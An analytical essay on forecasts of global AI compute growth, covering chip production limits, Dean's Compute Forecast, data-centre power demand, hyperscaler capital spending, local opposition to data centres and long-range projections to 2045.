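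Growth continued, however. CSET's later brief *Summary of Scaling AI* described training compute as growing more slowly in the early 2020s and suggested that demand for the largest models was slowing. Epoch AI's rate of 5× a year since 2020 is less than half the rate OpenAI found, but still very fast. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used roughly 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months from Lohn and Musser's figure for the end of 2021, the largest model in July 2025 would have used about 900 times as much as Grok 4.

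Lohn and Musser were therefore right that the trend would break, and their reasoning about cost was sound. They were less successful in predicting that AI progress would then depend more on better algorithms and specialised applications than on more compute, since developers went on to scale up training compute by three more orders of magnitude. The cost argument ruled out continued growth at 11.5× a year, but not growth at 5× a year.

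### Choosing a start date

The period OpenAI measured began with the system that made training on GPUs popular and ended with a Go program that used an unusually large amount of compute. Both choices made the trend steeper. Over the longer period since 2010, the training compute of notable models has grown 4 to 5× a year, according to the research that Pilz and colleagues cite.

Today's figures have the same weakness. Epoch AI's chip sales data gives quite different growth rates for additions depending on the first quarter in the calculation, even if the last is always the third quarter of 2025:

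| First quarter | Growth of additions per year |
|---|---|
| Q2 2022 | 3.4× |
| Q1 2023 | 4.1× |
| Q1 2024 | 2.6× |

The highest rate comes from starting just before the surge of 2023. A change in coverage also raises it, because the data includes AMD, Amazon and Huawei only from 2024. Epoch AI expects this to have little effect on its growth rate because, it says, these makers had less than 10% of production in early 2024. But its own estimates for the first quarter of 2024 put their share at about 25%. The growth rate from early 2023 falls from 4.1× to 3.7× when only Nvidia and Google are counted.

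An exceptional machine at the start of a series lowers the measured growth rate. Colossus was more than 50 times as fast as Summit, the US government supercomputer that led in 2019, a growth rate of about 1.9× a year. The trend for the top ten systems over the same period is 2.5×. Summit was far ahead of most of its rivals, so growth measured from it understates how fast the others caught up. Pilz and colleagues also found several systems from 2017 and 2018 that were well above their later trend. They had too little data from those years to include it, but they think an earlier start would probably have lowered their growth rate for the number of chips.

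The causes of growth change, so measuring from the earliest possible date is not always better. An average since the 1940s is a poor guide to what a company will pay for AI chips next year, and anyone who projects from a rate that includes 2023 is in effect assuming that demand will jump again as it did after ChatGPT. The 2.5× growth since 2024 is probably the best starting point for projecting additions. However, it covers less than three years, during which spending grew about 70% a year.

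## How projections to 2030 are built

The quickest way to project computing power is to extend the growth rate of the last few years. This method doesn't explain why computing power is growing, so it can't predict a slowdown. Projections based on OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling, for example, missed the slowdown that followed. Forecasters who want to account for the causes of growth usually estimate how many chips factories can make or how much computing power customers will want. Some add up the data centres that companies have announced.

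The most detailed public forecast of the factory kind is *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), published in April 2025 as background for AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Dean expected the world's stock of AI computing power to grow about 2.25× a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027.

### Chip efficiency times chip production

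Dean's growth rate is the product of two others. Chip efficiency is the computing power that a given area of silicon provides, and chip production is the total area that factories turn into AI chips:

1.35 × 1.65 ≈ 2.23

He rounds this up to 2.25.

The 1.35 is Epoch AI's estimate of the historical trend, which Dean checked against Nvidia's plans. He expected Nvidia's Rubin chip, the likely standard three years later, to be six times as fast as an H100. But he also expected a Rubin to contain about 2.4 times as much silicon, so speed per square millimetre would rise only 2.5 times (6 / 2.4). Over three years, that is about 1.36× a year (2.5^(1/3)).

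Leading AI chips need *wafers*, *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM) and *advanced packaging*, so output can grow only as fast as the scarcest of the three. Wafers are the thin discs of silicon on which factories make the processors. HBM consists of stacked memory chips that can deliver data very fast. Advanced packaging puts the processor and the memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*, conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between the two.

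Wafers were plentiful in 2023. Dean estimated that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made about 2.5 million suitable wafers that year, each with room for 28 working chips the size of an H100. That is enough for 70 million chips, of which about 2 million, or 3%, were made for AI. The other wafers went into products such as phones and laptops.

Packaging and memory were much tighter constraints. Production lines for both had grown about 2.5-fold in 2024, but TSMC planned to expand packaging by only 1.6× a year, and SK Hynix, the largest maker of HBM, projected a similar rise in demand. Dean guessed that both would beat these figures and double every year. He then divided by 1.2 because each new generation of chips is harder to make, which gives growth of about 1.65× a year. Both adjustments are judgement calls, and they nearly cancel out, so the result is close to the companies' own figures.

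| Dean's forecast | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon produced, in H100-sized chips | 5.5 million | 9 million | 16 million | 25 million |
| Computing power per unit of silicon (H100 = 1) | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| Additions, in H100-equivalents | 5 million | 11 million | 25 million | 60 million |
| Installed stock at the end of the year | 8.5 million | 18 million | 40 million | 100 million |
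| Data-centre power | 9 GW | 15 GW | 29 GW | 62 GW |

Multiplying the first two rows gives the additions, apart from rounding. The stock grows by slightly less than the additions because Dean assumed chips last about four years.

Efficiency rises by more than 1.35× in the last year of the table. The historical trend would bring it to 2.2, but Dean used 2.4 because in the AI 2027 scenario AI companies automate some chip design and produce many chips specialised for inference. The difference adds 5 million H100-equivalents (25 million × 0.2). The other 95 million do not depend on the scenario, so a reader can reject AI 2027's predictions about what AI will do and still accept most of its hardware forecast.

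### The leading company's share

Dean expected the leading AI company's computing power to grow 20- to 40-fold over roughly the same period, while the world's grew tenfold. The top of that range assumes that the leader's share of the world's AI compute quadruples. Dean estimated that OpenAI used about 5% at the end of 2024 and assumed that the leader would use up to 20% by the end of 2027. In yearly terms, the world's compute grows 2.25× and the leader's share grows 1.5×, so the leader's compute grows about 3.4×.

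This part of the forecast depends on which companies can raise money and which cloud providers rent chips to them, so data on factories is of little help. If the share grew 1.5× a year, it would also reach 100% only four years after reaching 20%.

The projection of a rising share has held up well so far. Dean projected that around the end of 2025 the leading company would have 9% of 18 million H100-equivalents, or 1.6 million. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI had about 1.7 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified that the company would triple its spending on compute in 2026, to $50 billion, so the share has probably risen further.

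### Checking the forecast against later counts

Dean's stock consists of the chips factories have produced, minus the oldest, so any check should compare it with chips sold rather than chips in use.

| Date | Dean's forecast | Sold | Running, if installation takes one quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 10 million | 9.6 million | 6.9 million |
| December 2025 | 18 million | about 20 million | about 16 million |
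| December 2026 | 40 million | about 52 million | about 41 million |

The first two rows of actual figures come from Epoch AI's sales data and its later total for 2025. The last row extends that total at 2.6× a year, the growth rate Epoch AI found for the year to mid-2026.

Dean forecast that total sales would quadruple in 21 months, and the forecast was a good one. His starting point was almost exactly right. His forecast was about 10% too low by the end of 2025 and, if the extrapolation holds, will be about 23% too low by the end of 2026. At 2.6× a year, total sales would pass 40 million around late September 2026, three months earlier than he forecast.

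Compared with running chips, the forecast of 18 million would be slightly too high for 2025, and the forecast of 40 million would be almost exactly right for 2026. *Largest AI Data Center* (Cottier, 2026) puts the world's running capacity at 20.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of March 2026. That is almost exactly what companies had sold three months earlier, which fits a one-quarter delay between sale and operation, though the estimate may itself assume such a delay.

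Dean's projection was probably too low because he underestimated the growth in packaging capacity. Epoch AI uses industry estimates that TSMC could package 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 a year later and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. If capacity rose steadily within each year, the midpoints imply that average capacity in 2025 was 2.1 times that of 2024, whereas Dean had allowed for 1.65 times. Multiplying 2.1 by his 1.35 for chip efficiency gives 2.8×, close to the 2.7× by which additions grew in 2025. So his efficiency figure looks about right, and the discount for harder manufacturing may have been unnecessary.

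He was right about which supplies were scarce. By the same Epoch AI estimates, the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of its most advanced processor wafers. By Dean's figures, AI's share of those wafers was 3% two years earlier, so it had roughly quadrupled.

The forecast was much less accurate on electricity. It projected that AI data centres would need 15 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, written for a scenario about Europe's place in the AI economy, puts the world's AI data-centre capacity at about 30 gigawatts at the beginning of 2026. Epoch AI's January 2026 count implies more than 20 gigawatts.

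Much of the error comes from overheads such as cooling. Dean assumed that an H100 needs 1,000 watts of data-centre power, about 1.4 times the 700 watts the chip itself can draw, whereas Epoch AI puts the ratio at about two. A forecast that is nearly right about computing power can therefore still mislead grid planners about electricity demand.

### Forecasts that start from demand

Consulting firms usually start from customer demand. McKinsey's *The cost of compute* projects demand for 156 gigawatts of AI data-centre capacity by 2030, which is 125 more than in 2025. The result depends on how much value businesses get from AI, so McKinsey also has a low scenario that adds 78 gigawatts to the 31 of 2025, for a total of 109, and a high one that adds 205, for a total of 236. Bain (2025) expects the world to need up to 200 gigawatts of compute by 2030, half of it in the US. The property company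 JLL also arrives at 200 gigawatts, but for all data centres, including those that run websites and company databases.

McKinsey's 156 gigawatts covers only AI, which it expects to make up about 70% of all data-centre demand in 2030. Its total is therefore about 156 / 0.7, or 223 gigawatts, which is higher than JLL's. Bain's number is harder to compare because Bain derives it from the growth of AI but calls it the *total* requirement.

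A forecast of demand is also different from a forecast of what companies will build. Bain calculates that meeting the 200 gigawatts of demand it forecasts would take $500 billion of investment a year, and that supporting this investment would take $2 trillion in yearly revenue. Even on generous assumptions, it finds that revenue would fall $800 billion short. This shortfall is a reason to doubt that companies will build all 200 gigawatts.

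Investors have been less cautious than this suggests. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that the largest technology companies' capital expenditure exceeded $400 billion in 2025 and should rise by 75% in 2026. That would be about $700 billion, although some of it pays for things other than AI.

Better algorithms also complicate McKinsey's forecast because they can change how much hardware a given amount of AI needs. McKinsey cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which in early 2025 reported large cuts in the cost of training and running its models. It expects such savings to have little effect on total demand because developers will use them to train and experiment more. That may well be right, but it is an assumption about developers' behaviour. A forecast based on how many chips factories can produce doesn't need this assumption,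 as long as customers buy every chip.

### Adding up planned sites

Announced data centres are more concrete evidence than demand or factory capacity, but they cover only the near future. Epoch AI lists large AI data centres individually, with the computing power each has or is expected to have on particular dates. Its June 2026 list ends in April 2028. The list is also incomplete. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that the tracked sites hold 44% of the world's AI compute.

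Even short-range plans can be wrong. In the June list, Colossus 2, in Memphis, was due to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, and no site anywhere was due to exceed that until October 2027. By November 2026 the largest data centre already had 1.5 million. Overestimates are just as likely, because companies delay or abandon projects they have announced.

Europe 2031 estimates the world total from chip production and uses announcements only to divide that total between regions. This is sensible because chip factories are already working close to their maximum, so a new data centre in France mostly takes chips that would have gone somewhere else. For Europe, the paper adds up known sites of at least 10 megawatts and gets about 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and almost 21 by 2031, assuming that companies build most of what they have announced.

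### Turning gigawatts into computing power

To estimate from these gigawatt figures how much AI the data centres could run, a forecaster has to guess how efficient the chips of 2030 will be.

The amount of computing power that McKinsey's 156 gigawatts would support depends heavily on the assumed number of H100-equivalents per gigawatt. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 890,000 per gigawatt. At that rate, 156 gigawatts would support about 140 million. Pilz and colleagues project that the leading AI supercomputer in 2030 will perform 2 × 10²² FLOP/s on 9 gigawatts. That is 20 million H100-equivalents, or 2.2 million per gigawatt, which would raise the total to about 350 million. The true figure is probably in between, because data centres in 2030 will still contain some older chips.

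The forecast looks rather modest next to this range. If total sales grew 2.6× a year from 52 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, they would pass 140 million around the end of 2027 and 350 million around the end of 2028. Unless growth slows sharply before then, the world will pass McKinsey's 2030 figure at least a year early.

Gigawatts also distort comparisons between countries. Europe 2031 puts China's share of the world's AI compute at 11.5% in gigawatts but only about 5% in H100-equivalents, because Chinese chips need more electricity for the same work. It still uses gigawatts because its readers have to plan power grids and Europe and the US buy the same hardware. H100-equivalents are the better unit for the argument about automation.

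### Past the factories already planned

Counting factories works well for about three years ahead. Suppliers announce their expansions in advance, as TSMC had done through 2026 when Dean wrote, and large errors in such plans are unlikely to appear suddenly. Each input can also be checked separately, so Dean's shortfall can be traced to packaging, whereas an error in a trend line could not be traced to a particular input.

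After that, the forecast depends on factories that nobody has ordered yet. Dean expected wafer supply to become the limit after 2027, when AI would be using a large share of the most advanced production lines. Growth in chip production would then fall from 1.65× a year to about 1.25×. If chips kept improving at the earlier rate of 1.35× a year, the computing power added each year would grow about 1.7× a year (1.35 × 1.25).

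Europe 2031 extends Dean's work through this slowdown, with growth falling from about 2.2× a year at present to 1.25× in 2031. If the yearly factor falls smoothly over five years, the stock grows about 12.5-fold, from 30 gigawatts to about 376. The forecast's own figure is 373.

Europe 2031 attributes the slowdown mainly to a shortage of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on wafers. It assumes that about 700 of these machines will exist by 2031. If they made only AI chips, they could produce enough for 780 to 870 gigawatts from 2026 onwards. Half of their capacity would be enough for 390 to 430 gigawatts, which Europe 2031 treats as a conservative upper limit.

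The forecast is less conservative than it sounds. Going from 30 to 373 gigawatts takes 343 gigawatts of new chips, about 40% of what the machines could make over the whole period. AI used about 12% of advanced processor wafers in 2025. The two percentages measure slightly different things, but the forecast clearly requires AI to take over much of the capacity that now serves phones and other computers. Buyers of AI chips may have to outbid phone makers for that capacity, and they could do so.

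Europe 2031 and McKinsey both start from about 30 gigawatts, so nearly all of the difference between their forecasts of 373 and 156 gigawatts comes from their growth rates. Over five years, Europe 2031's forecast requires growth of about 1.65× a year and McKinsey's about 1.38×. The IEA's satellite tracking of the most advanced AI data centres shows their capacity more than tripling in 18 months, which is at least 2.1× a year. This favours the higher forecast for now, though the newest sites probably grow faster than total capacity.

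A forecaster's assumption about growth after 2027 can double the projection for 2030. Europe 2031 says the AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, estimated in 2025 that AI compute would reach 435 gigawatts by 2030. To reach that from Dean's 62 gigawatts in 2027, compute would have to nearly double every year. If the amount of power added grew only 1.25× a year, the rate at which Dean expected chip production to grow once wafers ran short, the total in 2030 would be about 220 gigawatts.

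## What could slow the growth in the next few years

A shortage of EUV machines would probably slow growth only after 2027, but money, electricity or public consent could run out sooner.

### Whether training runs can keep growing

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (August 2024), the best-known study of these limits, estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow by 2030. At the time, training compute had been growing about 4× a year, and the largest models had used around 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Six more years at that pace would multiply this by 4⁶, or 4,096, giving training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030.

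| Constraint | What the study assumed for one run | Largest run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Communication delay | 290 to 440 microseconds per layer of the model | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP was probably feasible and that electricity would run short first.

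The electricity estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s. Each chip needed about 1,700 watts including cooling and other equipment, so the whole system needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times as large. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, 8-bit numbers to double the efficiency again, and training to take three times as long. Together these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, to roughly 6 gigawatts. Epoch AI also expected US data centres to have about 30 gigawatts available for AI in 2030. It guessed that the largest company would have a third of that and could use 80% of its share, or 8 gigawatts, for one run.

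AI's electricity supply has since grown much faster than the study assumed. The world had about 30 gigawatts of AI data centres by early 2026. If the US had 72% of this capacity, the same as its share of recent AI compute, it had more than 20 gigawatts, compared with the study's figure of 3 for all of North America at the end of 2023. Epoch AI had deliberately used cautious forecasts from utilities and analysts, and these were far too low. The study also estimated that a single campus could reach 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, and Amazon's site in New Carlisle already has about 1.1. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the power capacity of the largest site had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace, it would go from 1 gigawatt to 5 in about two years.

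The chip estimate also looks cautious now. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs almost 20 million H100-equivalents. If one company can get at most a fifth of the world's chips, as the study assumed, there must be about 100 million worldwide for such a run. Total sales will pass that around September 2027 if they keep growing 2.6× a year.

It is harder to judge whether a shortage of data will slow growth. The study estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text, and a common rule of thumb is to train on 20 tokens per parameter. All that text would suit a model with 25 trillion parameters. The usual formula for training compute (6 × parameters × tokens) then gives 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, less than half the target. Images and video might add the equivalent of another 400 trillion tokens, just enough to reach the target, but nobody knows how much they help a model to reason.

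Developers can also have models generate training data. This works best where checking an answer is easier than finding it, as in mathematics and programming. Reasoning models, which became common only after the study appeared, learn partly by attempting problems with checkable answers, and training reinforces the successful attempts. Epoch AI left generated data out of its estimate, so the actual data limit may be higher, although generating good data also uses compute.

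Communication delay matters because a model's layers have to work in sequence, each on the results of the one before. Suppose a model has 1,000 layers and each adds a delay of 400 microseconds. A batch of text then takes at least 0.4 seconds, so nine months of training allows at most 58 million batches, or 3.5 × 10¹⁵ tokens at 60 million tokens per batch. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the largest possible run is about 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP, almost 20 times the target. The study assumed servers of eight chips and suggested larger ones to reduce the delay. Nvidia now offers such servers, as racks of 72 chips.

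Such a training run would need hardware worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and Epoch AI did not try to settle whether companies would pay for it. *AI in 2030*, a later Epoch AI report, still found continued growth feasible but listed investor sentiment and tight regulation among the most credible reasons the trend might change.

### Capital spending and cash flow

Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, plan capital investments of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter alone, 84% more than a year earlier.

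In June 2026 Epoch AI compared this kind of spending with *operating cash flow*, the cash a company's business brings in before any investment. For these four companies and Oracle together, operating cash flow had grown about 23% a year since GPT-4 came out in 2023, while capital spending had grown about 70% a year. If both trends continued, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. A year later it would be about 1.4 times cash flow (1.7 / 1.23), and after another year about 1.9 times.

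Epoch AI also worked out when each company would reach this point. *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on the companies' results, gives their free cash flow, which is the operating cash flow left after capital spending.

| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 | When Epoch AI expected spending to overtake cash flow | Free cash flow, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | mid-2026 | −$33.5 billion |
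| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | Q1 2027 | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | Q3 2027 | −$2.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | Q3 2028 | +$18.6 billion |

Together, the four companies spent about $26 billion more than they brought in during the quarter, and Alphabet and Meta reached a shortfall earlier than their trends implied. But the quarter may be unrepresentative, because Alphabet had just paid a $5.2 billion EU fine and built up a stock of TPUs to sell, and Amazon collects much of its cash at the end of the year. Over the previous twelve months, the four companies still had $62 billion left over, 70% less than a year earlier.

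A company with negative free cash flow can keep building by using savings, borrowing or selling new shares. Meta had over $82 billion in cash and securities (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*), and Alphabet had raised $85 billion by selling shares (The Decoder, *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*). All five companies in Epoch AI's analysis were also profitable, since accounting rules spread the cost of a data centre over its useful life. In August 2026 Epoch AI studied Anthropic's finances and concluded that money was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth.

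But the companies now depend more on lenders and shareholders, who have become warier. *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026) reports that worldwide AI debt issuance fell from $113 billion in June 2026 to $23 billion in September. On 30 October, companies in the Nasdaq 100 share index lost more than $1 trillion in value. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) attributes this partly to fears about AI spending and partly to a poor forecast from Intel. One slow month for debt and one bad day for shares don't establish a trend, but a long period of either would be a serious problem for companies that plan to spend even more in 2027.

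Forecasts for that year differ a lot. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend $1 trillion, about 37% more than in 2026. According to the Chinese report, the industry expects $1.3 trillion, or 78% more. If the computing power that a dollar buys improves by 30% to 49% a year, additions would grow 1.8× to 2.0× in the first case and 2.3× to 2.7× in the second. Only the first would be a clear slowdown from the recent 2.5×, which falls within the second range.

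Low spending forecasts have a poor record. The Next Web (2026) reported that Wall Street's average forecast for 2026 spending rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July. Alphabet has also committed to $924 billion of future purchases, so it could not cut spending quickly.

### The leading companies' share

The leading companies can't keep raising their share of the world's compute for much longer. Epoch AI illustrates the limit with OpenAI and Anthropic, which together had an estimated 15% to 20% of the running total at the end of 2025. Suppose they have 20% and grow 4× a year while the world grows 3×. Their share then rises by a factor of 4/3 every year:

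20% → 27% → 36% → 47% → 63% → 84%

At their projected growth rates, OpenAI and Anthropic together would have more than 80% of the world's AI compute after five years and would need 112% of it in the sixth, so their growth has to slow to the world's rate before then. If the world's AI compute grows at its more recent rate of 2.6× a year, they would pass 80% in just over three years and reach 100% in less than four. They would reach the limit even sooner if Google, Meta and xAI grew as fast as they do.

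The leading companies could avoid the slowdown only if growth in the whole industry's computing power sped up to 4× a year. With chips improving by 30% to 49% a year, spending would have to grow by a factor of about 2.7 to 3.1 a year, from $1 trillion in 2027 to between $7 trillion and $9.5 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI puts $1 trillion at almost 1% of what the world produces in a year, so the 2029 spending would be roughly 7% to 9%. It thinks this much spending is feasible only if AI makes the economy grow dramatically faster.

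There are some early signs that the supply of computing power is tightening. The hourly price of renting a GPU rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. OpenAI expects its data-centre capacity to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, its expected growth is 2.5× a year from 2025 to 2027, down from 3× in both 2024 and 2025.

If OpenAI or Anthropic gets a larger share of the world's chips, that may lead to better models and shift some compute from other uses to running agents, but it does not increase the total number of chips.

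### Memory, packaging and grid connections

Some bottlenecks take years to clear even when customers have plenty of money. A new packaging plant needs specially trained staff and complicated equipment from many suppliers. HBM output was due to grow two- to threefold in 2024, but Epoch AI's 2024 study notes that much of this came from factories switching from ordinary memory. Manufacturers cannot repeat that indefinitely, since phones and laptops still need ordinary memory.

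Manufacturers have still expanded faster than they announced, as TSMC did with its packaging capacity in 2025. They could also shift processor wafers from other products to AI chips. The study estimated that the compute available for AI training in 2030 could be about ten times as high if TSMC made only AI chips on its most advanced production lines and if packaging and memory kept up. That is an extreme case, but Apple alone took around 90% of TSMC's newest generation of wafers in 2023.

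With electricity, the difficulty is that power grids grow much more slowly than data centres. Epoch AI's estimate for the largest data centres is recent, while the other figures are from its 2024 study and describe the US:

| Project | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Large AI data centre, from empty land to operation | under 2 years |
| Gas or solar power plant | under 2 years |
| Delivery of a large transformer | up to 2 years |
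| Connecting a new power plant to the grid | about 5 years |
| New transmission line | about 10 years |

A company can avoid the slowest of these by generating electricity next to the data centre. This is expensive by the standards of the power industry, but less so compared with the price of AI chips. A gas plant without carbon capture costs about $900 per kilowatt. An H100 needs 1.7 kilowatts, so its share of the plant costs about $1,500, or 5% of the chip's $30,000 price. Carbon capture and fuel raise this to around 20%. The study's projection was 40% by 2030, because the price of computing power falls faster than the amount of electricity it needs. Companies that can afford the chips can probably afford the power plants, but they would also need pipelines and permits.

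When electricity runs short, the first effect is a longer wait between buying a chip and using it. Suppose the stock of chips sold grows 2.6× in a year, but the wait also grows by six months. Running capacity would then grow only 1.6×, because six months of growth (√2.6, or 1.6×) would be sitting in warehouses. Late construction already affects spending. Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because data-centre capacity it had ordered from other companies arrived late.

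### Local opposition

People who live near proposed data centres can also stop them. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres. According to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026), all but one went against the industry. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Four communities there banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, about a fortieth of what the largest AI sites use, and five banned all data centres. Trapnell lists worries about water, electricity, land and noise. In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026), an organiser in Florida says that people on the doorstep almost always brought up utility bills and data centres.

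Estimates of the investment affected are large but hard to compare. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* counts at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first three months of the year. Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) gives a higher total for the year up to early October. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports $64 billion of halted investment in the third quarter, about 30% of what the four big companies spent that quarter. However, the cost of a project is usually spread over several years, and some of the cancelled projects might never have found customers.

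A cancelled data centre also reduces the world's computing power by much less than one would expect from its price. As long as chips are the scarcest input, those meant for a site in Ohio can go to one in Texas or abroad. The loss is mostly delay, plus whatever drawbacks made the second site less attractive than the first.

This reply is weaker if many places refuse data centres at once. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) cites New York's statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centres as part of a trend towards imposing restrictions before developers propose projects. Legislators in 14 states introduced moratorium proposals early in 2026, and a statewide ban in Maine failed by one vote in the House. In an October poll, 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new construction. If several large states followed New York, sites with enough power could become scarcer than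 chips. Because a large data centre takes nearly two years to build, the November 2026 votes would have little effect on running capacity before 2028.

### If spending stops growing

It is easy to mistake a slowdown for the end of growth. Companies add to the stock of chips every year, so the stock keeps growing even if they never raise their spending again. Total sales are on course for about 52 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, 32 million of them from that year alone. If spending then stays flat, growth depends on how much chips improve. The table compares this with continued growth at 2.6× a year, in millions of H100-equivalents:

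| End of year | Growth continues at 2.6× | Flat spending, chips improve 30% a year | Flat spending, no better chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| 2027 | 135 | 94 | 84 |
| 2028 | 352 | 148 | 116 |
| 2029 | 914 | 218 | 148 |

If spending stays flat and chips keep improving, total computing power still quadruples in three years. Retiring every chip sold before 2026 would remove only 20 million H100-equivalents. Even if companies halved their spending in 2027, they would add about 21 million that year, increasing the total by 40%.

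Developers can also do more with the chips they have by training new models on a fixed amount of compute and using better algorithms to reduce the compute each task needs. Meta, for example, has told investors that it expects its Muse AI to become more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. This is Meta's hope for its own product, but even half that gain would matter more than a year of new chips.

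A spending freeze would still substantially delay automation forecasts that depend on computing power. If the global stock of computing power grows by a factor of 2.6 a year, it will reach ten times its end-of-2026 level in about two and a half years. If spending stays flat and chips improve 30% a year, this would take more than five and a half years, so a capability forecast that required this much hardware would slip from the middle of 2029 to 2032.

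## Projections over several decades

A spending freeze would delay the forecast growth by a few years, but over several decades the choice of growth rate matters far more. Three constant rates illustrate this, each applied to the stock of about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The slowest, 1.35× a year, is the long-run improvement in computing power per dollar, so it roughly describes growth from better hardware alone. The middle rate, 2.25×, is Dean's forecast for the years to 2027. The fastest, 3.3×, is Epoch AI's trend for chip sales from 2022 to 2025.

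| Growth per year | After 10 years | After 20 years | H100-equivalents per person in 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.35× | 20-fold | 400-fold | 1 |
| 2.25× | 3,300-fold | 11 million-fold | 27,000 |
| 3.3× | 150,000-fold | 23 billion-fold | 57 million |

The last column uses today's population of about 8.2 billion. Decent data supports each rate, but the results for 2045 range from one H100 per person to 57 million per person.

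Long-range projections vary widely even if the fastest trend is assumed to be correct. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's data, gives a 90% interval of 2.7× to 4.1× for annual growth. After ten years, the high end gives 65 times as much capacity as the low end, and after twenty years more than 4,000 times as much. The interval covers only the uncertainty in fitting a line to past sales, not the chance that the trend itself changes, as it did when growth in newly added capacity fell from about 6× in 2023 to 2.5×. The data covers less than four years, so a projection to 2045 extends the trend to more than five times that length.

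### The electricity test

The electricity each growth rate requires helps narrow the range. The yearly growth factor for power use is the growth factor for computing power divided by the one for energy efficiency. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) puts efficiency growth at 1.4× a year, and Epoch AI's more recent overview, *AI energy use*, gives about the same figure. In the middle case, computing power grows 2.25× a year, so power use grows 2.25 / 1.4, or 1.61× a year, which is 115-fold in ten years.

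The AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would draw more than 10 gigawatts by themselves, so a 115-fold increase would bring that to over 1 terawatt (1,000 gigawatts). Epoch AI multiplies the chips' maximum draw by 2.5 to estimate the draw of whole data centres, which gives about 30 gigawatts and puts the middle case at 3.4 terawatts in 2035. According to Argus Media's *Solar surge halts fossil generation rise* (2026), the world used 31,779 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, which is an average of 3.6 terawatts.

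| Growth in computing power | AI's power needs in 2035 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1.35× a year | 21 GW | less than in 2025 |
| 2.25× a year | 3.4 TW | 95% of the world's electricity use in 2025 |
| 3.3× a year | 160 TW | eight times the world's energy supply in 2025 |

In the slowest case, AI needs less power every year because efficiency improves faster than computing power grows. The fastest case is impossible without a very large improvement in efficiency. *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source of new energy* (Evans and Nam, 2026) reports that the world's total energy supply passed 600 exajoules in 2025. That is an average of about 19 terawatts. If growth were 3.3× a year, by mid-2031 AI would need as much electricity as the whole world uses now.

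The middle case is harder to rule out. Solar power generated 2,778 terawatt-hours in 2025 and has been doubling about every three years, according to Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026*. Ten more years at that pace would bring it to 28,000 terawatt-hours, or 3.2 terawatts, which is nearly enough. But AI would have to use almost all of it, leaving almost none to replace coal or charge cars. In the tenth year alone, AI's power demand would grow by 1.3 terawatts, about 13 times the growth in all clean generation in 2025. Growth in solar power could also slow, as could growth in computing power. Growth in AI compute will probably fall below 2.25× a year before 2035.

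### The chip industry's energy warning

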